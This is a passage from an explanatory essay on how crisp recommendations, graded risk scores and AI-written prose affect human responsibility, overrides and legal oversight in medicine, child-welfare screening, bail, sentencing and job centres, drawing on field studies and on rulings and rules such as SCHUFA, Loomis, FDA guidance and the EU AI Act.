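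There is some evidence that the public does assign blame this way. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were for an accident, and whether the driver could have taken control in time. They blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. Doctors seem to have a similar worry. Physicians interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said that they remain responsible although they have no control over how the AI works. Their patients wanted physicians to remain responsible, and one said of AI-assisted decisions, "There has to be a physician behind it."

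A crisp recommendation can create a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for an outcome she did little to cause. If a tool is much better than its user, she has good reason to follow it almost every time, and her causal share is then close to the 12% that Douer and Meyer calculated for weak inspectors with a good system. When the tool fails, the decision is still recorded as hers. Douer and Meyer warn that calling such a person responsible may expose her to legal liability and lead her to blame herself.

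Fuzzy outputs can produce a different version of the problem. In the earlier example of the bedridden patients, a doctor who saw the same hedge for everyone made far fewer right decisions than one who saw each patient's score. Yet by Douer and Meyer's formula, the doctor who saw the hedge has a 100% share of responsibility. She controls the choice completely but lacks the information to make it well, so she meets the control condition for responsibility more fully than the knowledge condition. If the system's makers had the scores but chose to display a hedge, she is left with the blame for bad decisions that the withheld information could have helped her avoid.

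This criticism doesn't apply to all fuzzy outputs. A calibrated score, or a list of evidence that the doctor can check, gives her more information to decide with than "treat" does, so it is more reasonable to expect her to answer for the result. A useful test is whether a display that leaves the user more to decide also gives her more information. "Treat or wait" passes if it appears only when the case is close and the doctor knows that it appears only then.

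### From imagined cases to real ones

Nearly all of the research on blame asks people to imagine a case, which limits what it can show about professionals. In the malpractice studies, the patient is always harmed, because otherwise there would be no lawsuit. These studies therefore estimate the chance of liability after harm has occurred, not a doctor's overall risk, which also depends on how often her decisions harm people. Tobia and colleagues think a doctor's confidence that the AI's standard advice would hurt her patient should outweigh the legal advantage of accepting it.

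The mock jurors also worked alone from a page of text, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and have to persuade one another when they disagree. Tacconelli and colleagues add that their study used a single cancer case and that physicians from academic hospitals may have less forensic experience than the experts whom German courts appoint. Attitudes also change over time. Rejecting standard advice lowered the doctor's rating among American adults by 1.90 points in 2020 and by 0.71 points in 2023, so either figure may be a poor guide to what jurors think now.

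Many vignette studies change several things at once. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* compared three arrangements for making an imagined legal decision. They differed in what the AI did, how much authority the human had and how easily the human could intervene, so the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. It also notes that people might judge responsibility differently if the AI disclosed that it lacked crucial information. Testing this would need a new experiment, which would be particularly useful for the responsibility claim because the doctor and a later jury would both know from the disclosure what she had to find out for herself.

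Fears about a tool may also fade once people use it. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* evaluated software that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Radiologists interviewed for the study named liability as their main ethical and legal concern before the software arrived, and one said it made some colleagues feel "slightly vulnerable". At first some were wary of disagreeing with the software. They soon became comfortable overriding it, reasoning that it assessed each X-ray in isolation while they had the patient's history and earlier images.

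## How officials and clinicians use scores in practice

Public agencies have used risk scores for years and have records of what staff did with them and what happened to the people concerned. Many of these tools give a score or a category and formally leave the decision to a person. The records seldom include the reason someone departed from a score, so researchers have to infer from the results whether staff knew something relevant or were simply inconsistent.

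### Child-protection hotlines

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on county records such as the family's past contact with child welfare and the criminal courts. If the score for a child's risk of being placed in care reached 18, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. The county therefore used a graded score for most families and something close to a crisp recommendation for those with the highest scores.

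A software fault then created an unplanned test by sometimes giving the tool wrong inputs, often zeros where a family did have a history, so some of the displayed scores were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported these choices, as the agency opened a case after a visit for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

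Workers overrode the mandatory label too. They investigated 66% of the reports that carried it, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

In this county, workers clearly used their discretion to correct errors. They could do so because they had heard the call and could open the records the tool drew on, including the history that the software had counted as zero. It is less clear that the graded score prompted them to look. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was, which suggests that they relied more on the call and the records than on the number. They also caught scores that were too low much more reliably than scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They may have worried more about missing an abused child than about making an unnecessary visit.

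The county's call screeners do not seem to have trusted the tool much. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes earlier research in which they received little information about how it worked, considered it unreliable and made a collective game of figuring it out. General distrust could explain why they overrode the tool so often, but not why they did so more often when it was wrong.

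Discretion can also let prejudice in, so Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared the workers' decisions with what a fixed cut-off on the score would have produced:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
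| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers kept the score from widening the racial gap, but they hardly narrowed the gap that was there before. The comparison also slightly favors them, because the hypothetical rule would have investigated 58% of all children, many more than the workers did. The data cannot establish whether the workers or the score alone was more accurate. With the county's corrected data, the workers were right 50.4% of the time and the score alone 48.4%. In an earlier analysis of less reliable data, the score was more accurate by 4.5 points.

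### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly chosen households, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The score came with no recommendation. It mainly summarised the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud.

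Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this fell just short of statistical significance. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also fell, slightly but significantly. The teams investigated no more families than before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores, but they got better at recognizing children who were in danger for reasons the score did not capture. Among the children they decided not to investigate, those whose teams had seen the score came to less harm afterwards than those whose teams had not.

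The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When teams had the score, the share of discussions that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points, and the share that used words about time, such as "new" or "prior", rose by 4.3 points. Grimon and Mills think the score spared the teams from searching old files and gave them more time to consider the new allegation in light of the family's history. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

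This is the best field evidence that a graded score can accompany more attention to the particular case. But the other teams saw no score, so we can't tell from the trial whether a score works better than a plain "investigate". Grimon and Mills add that seeing any number, high or low, may have reminded people to think about family history.

Training probably mattered as well. Before the trial, the agency gave the teams examples of cases they should not decide by the score. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse must get a visit, and a child with a high score must not get one if the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect under state law. The examples showed the teams what the score left out. In the sales-forecasting experiment described earlier, showing people which facts an algorithm used also reduced their errors.

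The scale could easily have misled the teams. A score of 15 out of 20 sounds like a high risk, but it meant a 14% chance of removal, and even a score of 20 meant only 48%. The tool displayed these percentages in a corner of the screen, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20.

### Bail and sentencing

Judges who set bail in a large mid-Atlantic city did much worse with their discretion. By law, they are supposed to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, defined as a missed court date or a new arrest before trial. For each defendant, they received a short report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain, so they had both a graded output and a crisp one. They could override the recommendation for any reason. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, but more than half of the recommendations to detain.

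Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of those 80 misbehave. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have misbehaved, her departures from the scores led to two more defendants misbehaving. Nobody knows how the defendants she detained would have behaved, but the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

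On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, which confirms that an override rate is a poor measure of the quality of the overrides. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After a hearing for a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more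 likely to detain other defendants with low scores.

So most of these judges considered facts that the algorithm had not used, but often the wrong ones, as critics of open answers would expect. However, the judges had little chance to learn anything useful, because they usually decided from the written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. The Colorado teams listened to a full account of the allegation and talked until they all agreed. These differences in procedure seem at least as likely as the form of the output to explain the different results.

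Doctors do not always depart from standard advice wisely either. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues on guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors did no better than chance. In another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, possibly because they were better informed. Both studies concern written guidelines, not software.

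Sentencing is harder to evaluate because the law lets judges pursue several aims at once. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that after risk scores were adopted in sentencing, judges systematically departed from the associated recommendations in ways that suggested they had other objectives. The scores brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than his score suggests may be considering his youth, which is relevant, but may still make the predictions less useful. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

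### How organisations turn scores into rules

Kentucky offers the closest field comparison of a graded output with a crisp one. When someone is arrested there, a court officer telephones a judge, who decides within minutes whether to require money for the person's release. From March 2011, the officers used a checklist to give each defendant between 0 and 24 points. They told the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24), but not the total.

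McKay (2025) reproduces the checklist in *Who decides?*. Its categories conceal how far apart two scores are, as a made-up example shows. A defendant with another pending case (7 points), a previously missed court date (2), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scores 13, which makes him a moderate risk. If he cannot prove that he has a means of support, he gets one more point and becomes a high risk. Another man with the same record but no pending case scores 6, and the judge is told that he is a moderate risk too.

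In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. The checklist stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, but it hardly changed among high-risk defendants. The law also required the call to include the risk category, which some judges had not been hearing before, and this may explain some of the rise. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off.

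The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, since anyone who knew the category could have worked out the recommendation. Albright explains its effect by a change in who would take the blame. A judge's mistake is obvious when someone she releases commits a crime, but if she requires bail and the defendant stays in jail because he cannot pay, nobody will know whether he would have behaved. Once the legislature had recommended release, it shared the blame when things went wrong. Albright also cites reports that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

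This supports part of the responsibility claim, because it suggests that a crisp recommendation lets people feel less responsible for a decision. But it also shows a drawback of leaving them exposed to blame. When Kentucky's judges had only a risk category and would have taken all the blame, they required money bail from about two thirds of the defendants whom the state's own checklist rated low or moderate risk. Some judges may have had good reasons, but others may have been protecting themselves at the defendants' expense rather than taking responsibility.

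Albright measured bail decisions and had no record of what judges and officers discussed, so the study does not show whether judges paid less attention to individual circumstances once they had a recommendation. Judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended release, so they had not stopped deciding for themselves. Some followed the recommendation more closely than others, and an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023), found that the recommendation widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. A crisp recommendation therefore does not guarantee equal treatment if people can choose when to follow it.

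The cut-off was a political choice, since lawmakers could have used the same checklist with a different one. About 90% of defendants scored below the cut-off of 14, so the law recommended leniency for nearly everyone. Albright calculates that a cut-off of around 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice.

Allegheny County made its scores more binding in another way, by requiring a supervisor's approval, which gave a score of 18 or more some of the effect of an order. Before the county introduced the tool, workers investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71%. A hospital could do the same with the pneumonia patient's score. If its doctors needed a senior colleague's approval to withhold a ventilator from any patient who scored above 0.5, a score of 0.55 would work much like an instruction to treat.

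Poland's job centres went further. Staff interviewed each unemployed person using a computerised questionnaire, and the resulting score placed the person in one of three profiles. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, the profile determined what help the person could apply for. The questions sounded open but had fixed answers, with 22 to choose from for the main obstacle to returning to work.

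### Why staff go along with the output

The Polish clerks were allowed to reject the computer's profile, but they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch's report *Poland* explains that most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The labour ministry had described the tool as advisory but also wanted local offices to make more uniform decisions, so a clerk could reasonably conclude that the ministry did not want many overrides.

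*A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) describes child-welfare workers who are also under pressure to use algorithms to standardise decisions. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) points out that employees usually have no say in whether their organisation adopts such a tool. Their managers expect them to decide faster with it while checking suggestions they may only partly understand, and still hold them responsible for the results. In the research the paper reviews, some employees respond by avoiding the tool where they can, and those with little say accept its output without question.

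A clerk with ten minutes per person has no more time to think about a fuzzy output such as "0.55" than about a category such as "profile II". Because the fuzzy output leaves the decision open, it would take her longer to handle, so under the same workload she might fall back on a habit, such as giving everyone the cheapest form of help.

A graded output may not remove the fear of blame either. Albright reports that some medical professionals hesitate to depart from algorithmic recommendations because of liability, and quotes a school therapist who asked, about someone a tool marks as high risk, "you're just going to let them go?" The therapist was talking about the risk label, which a tool could display without recommending anything. The general practitioner mentioned earlier had a similar worry about a NEWS2 score of five.

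Many users also know too little about their tool to judge when to depart from it. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey of judges in Virginia, where risk scores come with explicit sentencing recommendations. Only 29% said they were "very familiar" with their tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge who does not know that a score already reflects a defendant's age may count age twice when setting the sentence.

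### Prose in place of a score

Public services are adopting general-purpose AI, which writes paragraphs instead of producing a score. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) examine what this means for the police in Britain, where officers can use such software to summarise witness statements or prioritise reports about vulnerable people. They argue that the line between the machine's judgement and human responsibility is fairly clear with a risk score but not with fluent text, because the software has already done part of the analysis. A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement, by leaving out relevant evidence or giving some of it too much emphasis.

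On this argument, prose may be the fuzzy output least likely to make people look for missing facts. The Colorado teams knew their score covered only the family's history, so they knew they had to assess the new allegation themselves. If a chatbot had instead summarised the whole file, including the allegation, in three balanced paragraphs but left out a teacher's remark about bruises, nothing on the screen would have shown the team that anything was missing. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of the technology until there is adequate evidence about its safety. In their paper, though, they argue about the nature of the technology and do not study officers using it.

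*Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* (Maas, Franssen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 59% of clinicians had used AI in their professional work, most often ChatGPT. Maas and colleagues also held two focus groups in the Netherlands with 22 clinicians, researchers and AI specialists. One clinician looked forward to letting AI do the writing because "reading something and checking will always be quicker than writing everything yourself".

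That is probably true, but a therapist who writes up a session herself has to decide what mattered in it, while one who checks a draft may notice only the errors in what it says. The participants mentioned keeping a human in the loop 11 times as a solution to their worries, and the danger of trusting AI too much only three times, all in the same group. With so few people, these counts mean little, and they reflect what professionals expect rather than how they behave when they have a draft to check.

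Evidence about an older tool may not apply to its replacement. Maas and colleagues describe Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders that had shown promise in a randomised trial when it followed fixed rules. The company running it for an American charity later switched on a generative AI feature by mistake. Tessa then began giving users dieting advice, and the charity suspended it from its site.

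Prose also makes the kind of research described above much harder. De-Arteaga and colleagues could find the overrides in Allegheny County because the computer had stored a number and a label for every report. When a paragraph names no action, a worker has nothing definite to override. To learn whether social workers add what an AI summary missed, an agency would have to keep each draft, the worker's final version and the original file, and pay someone to compare them.

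## What the law requires of advice and of the person who decides

Courts and regulators have had to decide when a person who receives a machine's advice still counts as the decision-maker. Some of their rules depend on the form of the output, and others on what people do with it. Few rest on evidence about how users behave.

### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company that only issues scores might think this doesn't apply to it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, said it merely sent information to its business partners, who made the decisions about contracts.

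The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which facts it had used and how much each one counted. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order it to do more, so she took the commissioner to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

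The CJEU answered that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to cover a probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. On the score's effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

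The judges also wanted to close a gap in the applicant's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score, and the bank generally could not, because it does not have that information. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards must include at least the right to have a human intervene, to express one's view and to contest the decision.

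SCHUFA's score was a graded output that no bank had to follow, but the CJEU did not accept that this kept the decision human. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the ruling relies on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another. The score clearly plays a determining role if a bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants below a certain score, but probably does not if its loan officers examine each file and refuse 600. The ruling sets no numerical threshold, but the profiles at the Polish job centres, where clerks rejected fewer than one in 100, would play a determining role under almost any threshold.

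A hospital would face a stricter rule, because the GDPR allows such decisions to use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Suppose doctors at a European hospital ventilated nearly everyone who scored above 0.5 and almost no one who scored below it. A lawyer could argue that the score was the real decision, and the man with pneumonia may be unable to consent to that. The argument is weaker than in the credit case because the CJEU was concerned about an outside agency that would otherwise escape the rules, whereas a hospital makes the final decision itself and has to answer for it.

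In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what explanation people are owed, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

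These rulings give people a right to an explanation and to a human who can intervene, but they do not show that the human will look at the case afresh.

### A score that judges may consider but not rely on

Wisconsin's judges faced a similar question about prison sentences. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included an assessment by COMPAS, a commercial tool that displays three kinds of risk as bars on a scale from 1 to 10, and he scored high on all three.

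The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor cited them anyway, and the trial judge told Loomis that, according to COMPAS, he was a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled 11 years, including six in confinement.

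In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. He had argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because its weights were a trade secret. The court replied that he could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the score, such as how many times he had been arrested. The company behind COMPAS was allowed to keep its method secret, whereas the CJEU later treated a credit agency's secrecy as a reason to bring the agency under the law.

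Loomis also argued that the score described a group and not him. COMPAS compares a defendant with people who have similar histories and does not predict the chance that this particular defendant will reoffend. The justices agreed that a sentence determined by such a score would raise constitutional problems. They therefore ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that a score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.

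They also required every report containing a COMPAS assessment to carry four warnings:

- The company has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

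In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a court may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. This distinction is hard to apply. A judge might be undecided between probation and prison on the other facts, then choose prison because of a high score. If she lists several independent reasons, she appears only to have considered the score, but without it she would have chosen probation. If she may never let the score change her decision, there is little point in showing it to her.

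The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. He may well have been right, but nobody can check, and a judge might sincerely say the same even if the scores had influenced him.

The warnings are identical in every report, so a judge can't use them to tell whether a particular defendant's score is misleading. They may lead her to trust all scores a little less, including the accurate ones. The justices expected the warnings to help courts give the scores appropriate weight, but did not require anyone to check whether they do.

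### Lists, single recommendations and risk scores in American medicine

The clearest legal preference for one form of output over another comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In 2016 Congress exempted some software for health professionals from the definition of a device, which spares its makers the FDA's device requirements. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

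- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

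These conditions don't mention lists or scores, but in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a guidance document for manufacturers, the FDA read a preference for lists over single outputs into the condition about supporting recommendations. A list of options could qualify, even a ranked one, but a single diagnosis or treatment could not, because the FDA regarded it as directing the professional rather than supporting her. The agency reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single output without considering other available information, which is very nearly the context claim.

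However, the FDA did not extend this thinking to graded scores. It counted a risk score or probability for a specific disease as a specific output, just like a single recommendation. For a non-urgent decision, a tool that displayed "treat or wait" could therefore escape regulation, while one that displayed "0.55" could not, even though a calibrated 0.55 gives a doctor more information.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced that guidance in January 2026 and is much less strict. The table assumes that the software meets all the other conditions for exemption, except in the last row, where the FDA considers the prediction too urgent for independent review.

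| Output shown to a professional | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, ranked or unranked | Exempt | Exempt |
| Single recommendation | Regulated | Not exempt, but the FDA will not enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for the coming months or years | Regulated | Not enforced in the FDA's examples |
| Risk score for the next 24 hours | Regulated | Regulated |

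FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the new guidance drops the sentence about risk scores. But the FDA still says that single outputs fail to qualify under the statute, and only promises not to act against some of them. FDA Law Blog points out that the agency can withdraw this promise if it sees a need. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for manufacturers, FDA staff members Faruq and Deoras (2026) classify a prediction of future heart disease in the same way, as failing the condition but having one clinically appropriate output.

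The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA does not explain how developers should judge whether a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". The agency's examples include a specific antibiotic, and one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. These examples suggest that software may give a single answer when the case is clear but should give a list when it is doubtful. This resembles the best results for prediction sets, which helped most on hard images and hindered people on easy ones. It is also more sensible than always requiring a list, which would encourage developers to add options that no doctor would choose.

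A ranked list can also steer the doctor towards one option. From "1. Ventilate. 2. Keep on the ward", a doctor can see which option the software rates higher as plainly as from "treat". Both versions of the guidance still allow ranked lists, provided that the decision is not urgent.

The 2026 guidance still warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, and says that this bias increases when there is little time to think. But the guidance no longer says that single outputs make the bias worse. The FDA has not published an experiment that explains the change, so removing the statement is no stronger evidence against the context claim than including it was in favor.

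### What independent review involves

The condition about independent review is more demanding than the rule about lists. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they developed it, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure indicates whether any expected information is missing from the patient's record.

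That would help the doctor treating the man with pneumonia if the tool had a field for his wishes and the field was empty. It wouldn't help if the tool had no such field, because the software can only report missing information that its makers expected. The makers would also have to list the kinds of facts the tool never uses.

The FDA also thinks that professionals cannot properly review advice when a decision is urgent. A patient whose breathing is getting worse may need a decision within minutes, so a tool that advised on his ventilator would probably be a regulated device whether it displayed "treat", "0.55 in favour" or "treat or wait". By contrast, the FDA's examples of software that can be exempt include a tool that lists guideline-based tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms.

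These rules cover what makers intend and provide. They do not require doctors to read the explanation, so a tool can qualify even if nobody does. The FDA says that developers may need to test whether their design meets the condition, but only "in some cases". The exemption determines whether the maker has to satisfy the FDA, not who is responsible for the patient's treatment.

Generative AI has reopened the question of form. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper that the FDA issued in August 2026. In it, the FDA proposes ranking outputs by how much autonomy the software has, and gives a health risk score as an example of a purely informational output. Four years earlier, it had grouped such scores with directives. The FDA also recognises that a conversation can begin with information and end by steering the patient towards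 an action, and asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes software for patients any less directive. It was right to ask, before writing a rule, whether such a hedge changes what people do.

### The power to disregard an output

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and many medical devices. The people in charge must be able to:

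- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

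None of this requires a fuzzy output. A tool that displays "treat" can comply if the doctor understands its limits and is free to reject its advice. A fuzzy output may make it harder to meet the duty to make outputs interpretable. A doctor cannot interpret 0.55 correctly without knowing whether it is a probability of survival or a degree of support for treatment. If one doctor reads "likely" as 55% and another reads it as 85%, at least one of them has misread it.

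The wording on over-reliance is also weaker than it may sound. Article 14 requires only that people be able to remain aware of the tendency, which a training session or a line on the screen might achieve. People who are aware of it may still rely too much on the system, and the article sets no standard for how many of the system's errors they should catch. It goes further only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule requires people to do something, not just to be able to do it, but two people can still make the same mistake if both trust the machine.

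The Act gives some weight to whether an output is merely preparatory. A system used in a sensitive field can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence decisions. But this exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, so a credit agency could not claim it by calling its scores advisory. The legislators and the CJEU took much the same view on this point.

Under the Act as passed, Article 14 was to apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A hospital or bank should therefore check the current consolidated text to see whether the duties bind it yet.

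### Auditing overrides

Even if the rules protect a person's power to override the software, the person may never use it. An organisation could check by recording what the software advised and what the person decided, and having someone outside the team review the records. Since the SCHUFA ruling, European lenders have a practical reason to keep such records, because a bank that says its staff decide for themselves will need evidence.

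Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a broader form of audit for American federal agencies, which reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. Each agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of every system it used in its decisions. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, but it would mainly examine the software. Even an accurate system can have users who never question it, or who question it at the wrong times, and override records would show this.

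The rate of overrides is not enough, because good and bad judges in the bail study overrode the algorithm about equally often. Auditors could instead use old cases with known outcomes and change some of the scores. Suppose they give two hotline workers the same 40 reports, 20 with accurate scores and 20 with false ones:

| Worker | False scores overridden | Accurate scores overridden | Override rate |
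|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 40% |
| Second | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 40% |

Both workers override 16 scores, but only the first can tell which ones to distrust. The software fault in Allegheny County was in effect an accidental test of this kind. A deliberate test would be safer, because no real child's case would depend on a false score. But workers who know they are being tested may take more care than usual.

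Setting a target for how often staff override scores would do harm. A bank worried about the SCHUFA ruling could tell its staff to reject one score in ten, which would make its decisions look more human but make some of them worse.

Auditing is easiest when the output is crisp. If the screen shows "treat" and the doctor withholds the ventilator, she has overridden it. If the screen shows 0.55, the auditors first have to agree on a threshold, and a doctor who thinks a failed attempt is worse than a missed chance could reasonably use a different one. If the screen shows "treat or wait", neither choice counts as an override. An organisation that wants to hold people to account for how they use advice therefore has some reason to prefer crisp outputs.

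### Requiring written reasons

A record of overrides shows what people did, and written reasons can show why. Justice Abrahamson, also in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that a judge who considers a risk assessment must set out "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. The EU's AI Act similarly gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

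Such duties serve two purposes that Caputo distinguishes. They let outsiders understand the reasons for an official decision, and they let them know which official or institution is responsible for it. A signed explanation can do both without any change to the software's output. It is also better evidence than a signature alone that someone has taken responsibility, though people can invent reasons afterwards or copy them from the screen.

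If staff have to explain only their overrides, following the advice becomes the easy choice. A clerk with ten minutes per person would spend half that time on a five-minute explanation, and can avoid it by accepting the computer's answer. Kentucky kept this burden small by accepting reasons as short as "flight risk", but a reviewer learns almost nothing about the defendant from that. Requiring reasons for every decision would remove this incentive to follow the advice, but it would add paperwork and probably lead to more stock phrases.

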